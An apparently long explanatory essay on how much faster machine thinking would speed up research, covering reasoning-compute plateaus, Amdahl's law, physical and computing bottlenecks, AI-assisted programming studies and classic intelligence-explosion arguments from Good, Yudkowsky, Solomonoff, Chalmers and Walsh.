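Other studies also find this flattening. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation spent on each question, then levels off. It levels off early on easy tests, where the model soon gets nearly everything right. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared the effort settings that companies offer with their models and found sharply diminishing returns above a moderate setting in every model family it covered. At the highest setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on a set of science questions and GPT-5.2 did worse on a programming test.

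*ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found one large improvement when they started to reason at all, followed by "a long shallow plateau". A larger token allowance made little difference, partly because the models used only 7 to 20% of their allowance at the medium setting.

Extra reasoning also can't make a model solve a problem that is far too hard for it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles that ranged from trivial to hard for people. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest and 5.7% of the hardest. Qwen3 235B, an open model, went from 69.5% to zero. Models wrote roughly 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest, so stopping early doesn't explain the failures. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more when a problem is harder,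 so long answers would contain more errors even if every extra token helped. The puzzle results therefore don't show that long reasoning makes answers worse.

These results partly support Walsh. Each model had a range of problems on which more thinking helped, and outside it the extra time was mostly wasted. But better training can extend that range, as it did when companies taught models to reason at length. A faster machine can also spend its time on things other than a longer answer to one question, such as testing its work or learning.

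### Many copies or one fast mind?

A company that can't make a model think faster can often run more copies of it. This works well when a problem divides into independent parts, or when the copies can each make their own attempt and someone can recognise a good answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

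1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy of a mind has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will solve it. A thousand copies would still fail if each had no chance.

Gwern suggests running ten fast, simple models side by side and having another model choose the best result. He thinks this could match a slower model about ten times the size. He says the main weakness is redundancy. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten attempts may be worth far fewer than ten independent ones.

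Choosing the best answer can be just as difficult. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task, tripling the cost. Combining the three answers by majority vote raised the average score by only 0.5 points, and combining them by consensus lowered it by 0.2. Using the correct answer to pick the best of the three raised the score by 4.5 points. The three runs had produced better work than a single run, but there was no good way to identify it without the correct answer. A mathematical proof that a computer can check, or a program with reliable tests, doesn't have this problem.

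More copies of a mind can't substitute for a faster one when steps must happen in order. Suppose a project has 30 such steps, each of which takes a person a day. A thousand people would still need 30 days, while one person who thought a thousand times faster would need 43 minutes. Most projects combine steps that must happen in order with work that can be divided. If a tenth of the work must happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, a thousand copies finish about ten times as fast as one.

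Braun's chess program shows the same conflict on a small scale. To reach 100,000 searches in less than five seconds, it ran 16 at once. Each search had to choose its line of play before the results of the others came in, and some of those results might have led it to a more useful line.

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do almost anything that a group can, because it can do each member's work in turn. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together might find it only slightly sooner than one. A group benefits from having members who know different things and approach problems differently, but a fast mind could also learn several subjects and try several approaches. It would also avoid much of the effort of communicating. *Superintelligence 5* points out that large organisations are slow compared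 with the people in them. A shop's managers may spend months working out how to deal with theft, but when somebody steals a packet of chewing gum, the shop reacts no faster than the employee who sees it.

Human science is the largest example of many minds working in parallel, and readers of the guide disagreed about what to learn from it. One claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. This reader had counted the advances in four lists but hadn't published the analysis. The reader blamed the decline on limited attention, since scientists can't read most of what other scientists write. Another reader, who had worked on the material graphene, thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. This reader's first graphene experiment was simple, and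 each later one was much harder than the last.

The two explanations have different consequences for a fast mind. If attention is the problem, a single mind doing the work of a thousand scientists would largely avoid it, because it would already know its own results. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the fast mind too would find each advance harder than the last, so a thousand times as much thinking would produce far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

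### Contests that reward speed

In some tasks speed can take the place of intelligence. Gwern describes a trade-off, familiar from control theory, between a controller's speed, accuracy and intelligence. A robot arm that moves at a metre a second travels 20 centimetres in the fifth of a second that a person takes to react, so a person steering it has to predict where it will be. If a computer corrects the arm every millisecond, the arm moves only a millimetre between corrections. The computer can therefore get by with much cruder predictions, and even a badly made arm can do surprisingly well.

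Speed matters even more against an opponent. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, without any insight into the opponent, by watching the person's fingers and choosing its own shape a moment later. In high-frequency trading, a firm that reacts a nanosecond sooner than its rivals may win most of the trades. Gwern's other example is AlphaStar, an AI system that played the strategy game StarCraft. It controlled its units so quickly and precisely that it could win without better strategy, so researchers try to limit the speed of such programs.

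A machine could use its speed to beat people at trading or fighting while understanding less than they do. Intelligence can also make up for a lack of speed, and Gwern notes that, at the extremes, a little intelligence can offset a lot of speed. A somewhat more intelligent controller can make up for being much slower and having a clumsy robot hand.

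## What would slow a fast mind down?

Most work includes steps that faster thinking can't shorten, such as a robot moving its arm. A faster mind would still have to wait for machines, materials and other people, so the time it saved would depend on how much of the work was thinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. His reasoning applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If the first part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

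S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up one part of a project doesn't shorten the other parts, and they limit how much faster the whole can go. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for laboratory results. A mind that thinks a million times faster would do the thinking in about eight seconds, but the project would still take ten days, so it would go only about ten times as fast. If 99 of the 100 days were spent thinking, it would go about a hundred times as fast.

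| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

When thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, a mind ten times faster achieves more than half of the maximum possible speedup. For most projects, it therefore makes little difference whether machines would think a thousand or a million times faster than people. It matters only for work that is almost pure thought, such as mathematics.

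Amdahl's law is consistent with Harris's claim that a machine could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The machine in the example could do far more thinking than that during its ten days of waiting, but the laboratory results would not arrive any sooner.

Nobody has measured how much of research as a whole is thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, which is a share of money rather than time. Using 70% as p in Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 3.3 times. But the paper uses a different formula, in which research effort grows with the amount of thinking raised to the power 0.7. Leaving aside a further exponent for total effort, a million times as much thinking would then produce about 16,000 times as much research. The results differ because the paper's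 formula, unlike Amdahl's law, lets more thinking make up for a shortage of everything else.

### Work that keeps its own pace

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much research needs equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. Many laboratory processes take as long as they do because of chemistry or biology. The clock times below are typical round figures.

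| Process | Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 14 days | 38 years |
| Concrete hardens to its standard test strength | 28 days | 77 years | 77,000 years |
| A factory turns a blank wafer into advanced chips | 3 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| A company builds a chip factory | 3 years | 3,000 years | 3 million years |

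Training a large AI model can also take months, and the chips don't finish any sooner if the researcher who started the run thinks faster. Human decisions are slow too. If a government allows 30 days for objections to a new power station, a mind a million times faster than ours would wait 82,000 subjective years for the consultation to close.

The chip engineer told Erdil that dedicated circuits could run a million times faster than a brain, but didn't expect that speed to be useful for robots or research. A robot's limbs can't move a million times faster, and its camera needs time to gather enough light for each picture. The engineer expected the physical world to limit research at much lower speed-ups.

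### Distance

A signal in optical fibre travels 200,000 kilometres a second. The far side of the world is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a message and its reply take at least a fifth of a second. For a mind a thousand times faster than a person, this is equivalent to a wait of 3 minutes 20 seconds. For a mind a million times faster, it is equivalent to 2.3 days. Real cables don't take the shortest route, and the equipment along them adds more delay. Sending the signal at the speed of light in a vacuum would save only a third of the time.

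Shorter distances matter as well at a millionfold speed-up. A mind in New York that sent a question to London would wait more than 15 subjective hours for the answer. Even across a 200-metre data centre, the round trip would take two subjective seconds, a little less than the delay when people on Earth talked to astronauts on the Moon. Minds this fast could hold a normal conversation only with others in the same building. Copies on different continents would each do days of work while waiting for an answer, and might easily duplicate each other's work.

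### Faster coders and busier reviewers

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has sped up writing code far more than the work that follows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer asks colleagues to check and merge into the main program. The study's data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

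In April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows as developers gain experience with the tools.

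Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to reverse their changes more often, but that is a coarse test of quality, because code can work for months and still be hard to maintain.

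Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's effects from lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
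|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (sets of related changes saved together) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users need more time to find the good ones.

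The two studies have different strengths. The one by He and colleagues covers a single company, where they could see who reviewed what and so find out where the extra work went. But the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so they regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Demirer and colleagues cover far more people, but mostly through their public projects. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This makes the groups more alike, but developers may still have taken up AI just as they were about to start a busy period.

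Random assignment would give better evidence of cause, but it has been hard to arrange because developers are reluctant to work without AI, as METR (2026) found in its follow-up trial. METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay.

Neither study measures how valuable the software was. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. Both describe people using AI, so they show what happens when a machine speeds up one step and people still do much of the rest. A machine that could also review, test and release software would remove these bottlenecks. In the model Demirer and colleagues use, a modest improvement near the end of the chain can raise final output more than a large one at the start, because fewer human steps follow it.

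### Do faster researchers need more chips?

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes large numbers of chips. If the number of chips stays the same, researchers who think faster may spend longer waiting for results. How much they would still gain is a central dispute about the future pace of AI.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine three companies with the same total computing power for research, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of labour.

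| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Usual mix at such a company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose machine researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp. They guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. By the same reasoning, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

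The guess of 20 times the progress already allows for a severe bottleneck. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers, each with 50 times as long to work, which makes 2,500 times as much labour, and the labour is also better. In the scenario, running the machine researchers also takes a fifth of the company's computing power.

The argument assumes that speeding researchers up helps about as much as slowing them down would hurt. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a counterexample from farming, where a field given a hundredth of its usual water produces much less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly increases the harvest. They doubt that AI research happens to be at a point where less would hurt so much and more would help so little, because the field kept advancing as its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. Researchers at the start of that period made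 progress with far fewer chips each. But the largest models were also far smaller then, so a full-scale experiment took little computing power.

Economists describe how well one input can make up for a shortage of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. The overall speed-up is then

S = (p × s^ρ + 1 − p)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and p now measures how strongly progress depends on thinking. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. A lower σ means a tighter bottleneck. When σ is below 1, there is a maximum speed that no amount of thinking can exceed.

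Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines these limits in response to an argument by Epoch AI, which had borrowed an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, with this estimate, AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than it does now, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The table applies the formula to other values, with thinking and computing power equally important (p = 0.5).

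| σ | Maximum speed-up | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | Programming, as estimated by Demirer and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 2 | Amdahl's law |
| 0.7 | about 6 | American manufacturing |
| 0.83 | 32 | Low end of Davidson's likely range |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | Middle of Davidson's likely range |
| 1 | no limit | High end of Davidson's likely range |

The estimate for programming is stricter than Amdahl's law because it treats the reviewers' hours as fixed. A programmer who works alone can write code faster and spend the time saved on checking it, but if other people check the code, writing it faster doesn't give them more hours to do so.

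Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from periods in which the ratio of labour to equipment changed by only about a factor of two, but machine researchers could change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding more workers, not of adding cleverer or faster ones. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. People may take decades to reorganise an industry, but Davidson thinks fast machine researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

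Davidson also argues that the bottleneck is experiments, not chips. If better software halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Researchers with plenty of time to think could design each test more carefully, use smaller models, and stop unpromising runs early. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These judgements come from his reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurements. They also depend on the assumption of equal importance. With σ at 0.83, raising the weight of computing power from 50% to 70% would lower the maximum from 32 to about 6.

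Sceptics reply that small experiments may not reveal what matters in large models. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader asked whether researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The reader thought models that small were too weak to learn such reasoning, so the experiments would have taught researchers nothing. Greenblatt suggested that a company could aim for a smaller final model and so run many experiments near full size. He roughly estimated that cutting the final training run a thousandfold would set the company back about four years of progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up. The reader agreed that this could work.

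Davidson argues instead that progress in AI software hasn't depended on near-full-size experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments had been essential, he says, progress should have slowed, and it didn't.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If chips and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies no maximum speed.

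Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of full-size experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay because AI models grew so quickly. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster thinking without more experiments would produce no extra progress.

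The data are too thin to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

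Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't slow progress much at first but could later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, better software could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, of computing power for experiments and of computing power for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both computing shortages out of its model.

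### Making the slow part smaller

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but a fast mind could use its spare time to reduce it. If the slow part shrinks by a factor of r, the speed-up becomes

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

If more careful planning cut the laboratory work in the 100-day project from ten days to two, the project would finish about 50 times faster instead of ten times faster. That fivefold cut in waiting would save far more time than making the mind another million times faster.

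Simulation can replace some experiments. Car makers crash many designs on a computer before they build one, because they know how metal bends and breaks. But nobody can simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial. Simulations also take computing time, which faster thinking doesn't reduce, and the simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku ran up to 32 times slower than a real one. Davidson describes an extreme case, only as a toy example, in which machine researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads instead of running it on chips. This would use far more computing power than it saved, because the machine researchers would also run on chips.

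A fast mind could also save time by running more experiments at once. Suppose a biologist is looking for one harmful gene among 1,024, and each test takes a week. She can find it with ten tests in ten weeks by testing half of the remaining genes together each time. If she tests every gene separately at the same time, she needs only one week but about a hundred times as many tests. For a mind that experiences a week as thousands of years, the extra tests may be worthwhile if the laboratory has room for them.

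Waits caused by queues, office hours or human approval are easier to shorten than those caused by chemistry. A company can run its laboratory all night, or let machines make decisions that people used to make. The software company let machines take over some code review, which meant less human checking. Other delays occur because researchers want to know what happens over a set period. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless doctors accept an earlier sign, such as lower cholesterol, as a substitute for counting heart attacks.

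## Does the speed gap lead to a technological singularity?

A machine that speeds up research can also speed up the development of better machines. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress will keep accelerating instead of settling at a faster pace. Most versions of the singularity hypothesis contain such a feedback loop, but they differ about whether it depends on how fast the machines think, how many of them there are, or how good they are at design. The gap in speed between neurons and transistors matters directly only if thinking speed drives the loop.

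### Machines that design machines

The classic version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

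This argument depends on skill at design, not on speed. Good expected computers' pulse rate to become a million times the brain's, but he didn't infer that they would think a million times faster. Because the brain does so much in parallel, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may therefore perform many more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need.

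Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no reason for the factor of two. If an ultraintelligent machine instead cost a thousand times as much, there might be a long wait between the first machine as clever as a person and the first that was much cleverer.

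Vinge gave speed a larger role. Animals adapt to most problems at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to run such simulations much faster still, and to create even more intelligent minds in less and less time. But he regarded greater intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed.

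Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate the complex work of design, and nothing would ever "wake up". Clock rates did level off soon afterwards, but because of heat rather than the design problem Vinge described.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his version on long-term trends in technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next 25 years will bring a century of progress at today's rate. That figure is correct if the rate doubles at the start of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, 25 years bring about 67 years' worth of progress, and a century's worth takes about 30 years. In either case the growth is exponential, and Walsh points out that an exponential curve such as 2ᵗ has no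 mathematical singularity. It becomes very steep but is never infinite, unlike 1 ÷ (1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

### Four years to infinity

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky described a loop driven by the speed of thought itself. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *The Singularity* (2010) as a short statement of what he calls the "speed explosion". He distinguishes this from the intelligence explosion and says either could happen without the other.

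The passage starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Those are two years of work by human designers. Suppose that programs of human ability take over the work, and that they run on the computers they design. Their first doubling still takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months:

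2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into four years. More generally, if the first generation takes T years and each generation thinks k times as fast as the one before, the total is

T + T/k + T/k² + … = T ÷ (1 − 1/k)

The total is finite whenever k is greater than 1. If T is two years, the total is about 2.2 years when each speed-up is tenfold and 22 years when each is only 10%.

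Nearly all the growth comes at the end of the four years. After 20 generations, the designers think about a million times as fast as people, and only two minutes remain. Chalmers supposes that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent than the last. After 20 generations, the designers would then be 6.7 times as intelligent as they were at the start. They would need 49 generations to become a hundred times as intelligent, which he suggests might count as superintelligence. To stay on schedule, they would have to complete the 49th in about a fifth of a microsecond, during which light travels less than 70 metres.

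Physics would stop the doublings long before speed became infinite. The energy an ordinary chip uses for each switch could fall about a thousandfold before random errors became a problem. Even if engineers could turn the whole saving into speed, it would allow only ten doublings. The designers would finish those a day and a half before the four years were up. But a thousandfold speed-up within four years would still be extraordinary. Chalmers accepts that physical laws rule out infinite growth, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near the limits they set.

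Yudkowsky's essay also gave a date, 2021, by combining the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces the passage. Two years after the essay, Yudkowsky (1998) said in an email, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback. He did not think it plausible, because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay the same forever or that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He still defended its lesson that past human progress is a poor guide once technology can improve the minds that develop it. He has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete.

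### A delay that faster thinking can't remove

The series adds up to four years only because every part of the work gets faster. Suppose that each generation also needs three months to manufacture its chips, however fast the designers think. Then n generations take

4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/4 years

| Generations | Thinking speed compared with the start | Time if all the work speeds up | Time with three months of manufacturing each |
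|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | just under 4 years | 6.5 years |
| 20 | 1 million times | just under 4 years | 9 years |
| 40 | 1 trillion times | just under 4 years | 14 years |

The total no longer has a limit. The designers' own work soon takes almost no time, and progress settles at one generation every three months. Thinking speed would then rise 16-fold each year until it reached physical limits. This exponential growth would never become infinite, but it would be far faster than anything the chip industry has achieved.

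With a longer delay, even this advantage disappears. If each generation needed a new chip factory that took three years to build, and the designers had to finish each factory before starting the next, thinking speed would double every three years. Walsh says the number of transistors on a chip has doubled every two years since 1975. If so, people working at human speed have kept up a faster pace.

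Machines that improved their own software would still have to wait for training runs and experiments, though not for factories. How long they would wait depends largely on which side is right in the dispute about computing power.

### More machines instead of faster ones

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and mentions in a note that Solomonoff also discussed a rapidly growing population of machine researchers. In the equations of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, only the population matters. Money buys machine researchers, more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing lets the same money buy more researchers:

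dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and equals 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machines, and x is how much computing power a dollar buys compared with the start. A is 0.173, which makes the price of computing halve every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1) ÷ 2

Once the size of the community, c, is large, a community ten times as large grows about a hundred times as fast. Under exponential growth, it would grow only ten times as fast. This faster growth makes c infinite on a definite date.

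Solomonoff expected that by about 2025 it would cost $100 million to buy machines equal to the whole community. If someone then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1, and he calculated that c would become infinite after 11.11 years. With ten times the spending it would take 4.62 years, and with a tenth of the spending, 21.51. Solving his equation gives 11.0, 4.5 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too high. With R at 0.1, c takes nearly ten years to reach 10, another year to reach 100, and six more weeks to become infinite.

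He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, because they assume that new technologies will always arrive to make computing cheaper. But he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years. To convey the shock, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested that he had been too cautious about large machines. Scientists have to share ideas through slow speech and writing, while the parts of a single machine could rapidly access each other's work. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science.

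### When improvements get harder to find

So far each improvement has taken as much research as the last. Suppose instead that each generation needs d times as much research as the one before, while the designers still become k times as fast. Each wait is then d/k times as long as the previous one. If d is smaller than k, the total is

T ÷ (1 − d/k)

Progress therefore accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder. The table shows what happens when speed doubles with each generation and the first generation takes two years.

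| Research needed, compared with the previous generation | Time for ten generations | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 years | Each takes half as long as the last |
| 1.5 times | 7.5 years | Each takes a quarter less time |
| 2 times | 20 years | Each takes two years |
| 2.5 times | 67 years | Each takes a quarter more time |

In every row the designers end up about a thousand times as fast as they began, but progress accelerates only in the first two rows. Solomonoff's equations have the same threshold. With steady spending, c still becomes infinite if each halving of the price takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

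The factor k measures the speedup in research, which may be much smaller than the speedup in computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thinks it would be "way off base" to expect them to add transistors only as quickly as the industry did in 1998. The engineers do much of the work in their heads, and old computers would not slow their brains. For human designers, doubling computer speed therefore gives a k much closer to 1 than to 2. The speed explosion needs designers whose thinking speeds up with the chips.

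### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers tries to show that an intelligence explosion is likely even if speed doesn't count as intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

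1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together, the premises imply that there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which are things that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

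He offers two main arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise holds if people create AI by a method they can easily extend. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers could improve the learning process or continue it for longer. Whole brain emulation does not qualify, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. An emulation on fast hardware would satisfy the first premise but not provide AI+ by itself, though it might still help by finding another method sooner.

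The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, then enough generations will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers uses speed only to argue that this would happen soon, because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than human brains.

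His argument doesn't require a single measure of intelligence, either. It would be enough if better programmers could create even better ones, and if other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improved along with programming. The argument therefore depends on these abilities improving together, but a machine could become an excellent programmer without becoming much better at, say, making peace.

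### Walsh's objections

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. Besides the fast-dog argument, his main arguments are about self-improvement, diminishing returns and limits.

Walsh thinks that defenders of the singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, for example, but the improved systems had not made deep learning itself any better. People had to do that, and they found it difficult. Humans also find it easier to learn a particular task than to learn how to learn. He therefore asks why Chalmers should expect anyone to improve the learning algorithm soon after human-level AI arrives.

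This objection has weakened since 2016, because language models can now write and test programs, including those that train other models. Nothing prevents such a system from working on learning algorithms. But it may still find improvements slowly, and being able to contribute to the work doesn't guarantee that self-improvement will accelerate.

Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point. He says the argument assumes what it sets out to prove if it takes for granted that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start the explosion. Chalmers also considers the possibility that they are not clever enough. He replies that people seem able to emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them, which is some reason, though not proof, to think that they can start the process.

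Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a machine that improves itself infinitely often without getting far. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, he says, the machine will never do more than double its intelligence. This holds if the first gain is 50%, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 2. With gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, as in an example from Chalmers, the machine would end up only about 21% more intelligent than it began.

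Gains can shrink without leading to a ceiling, though. If successive generations of a machine gained 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on times the original machine's intelligence, the total would eventually pass any number. But the machine would need about 4,500 generations to become ten times as intelligent as the original, which at three months each is more than 1,100 years.

Chalmers expects returns to grow instead of shrinking. He argues that Alan Turing's design ability was not much greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The example suggests that small differences in ability can matter a great deal, but it compares what two people achieved, while the proportionality thesis is about how much more intelligent each machine in a long series would be than its designer. Chalmers also says that a limited gain in intelligence together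 with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This is the only place where he relies on speed to make up for a failure of the main argument.

Machines may also run into fixed limits. Walsh accepts that human intelligence may not be near any limit, but sees little reason to assume that the limit is far above us. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to produce human intelligence close to the limit.

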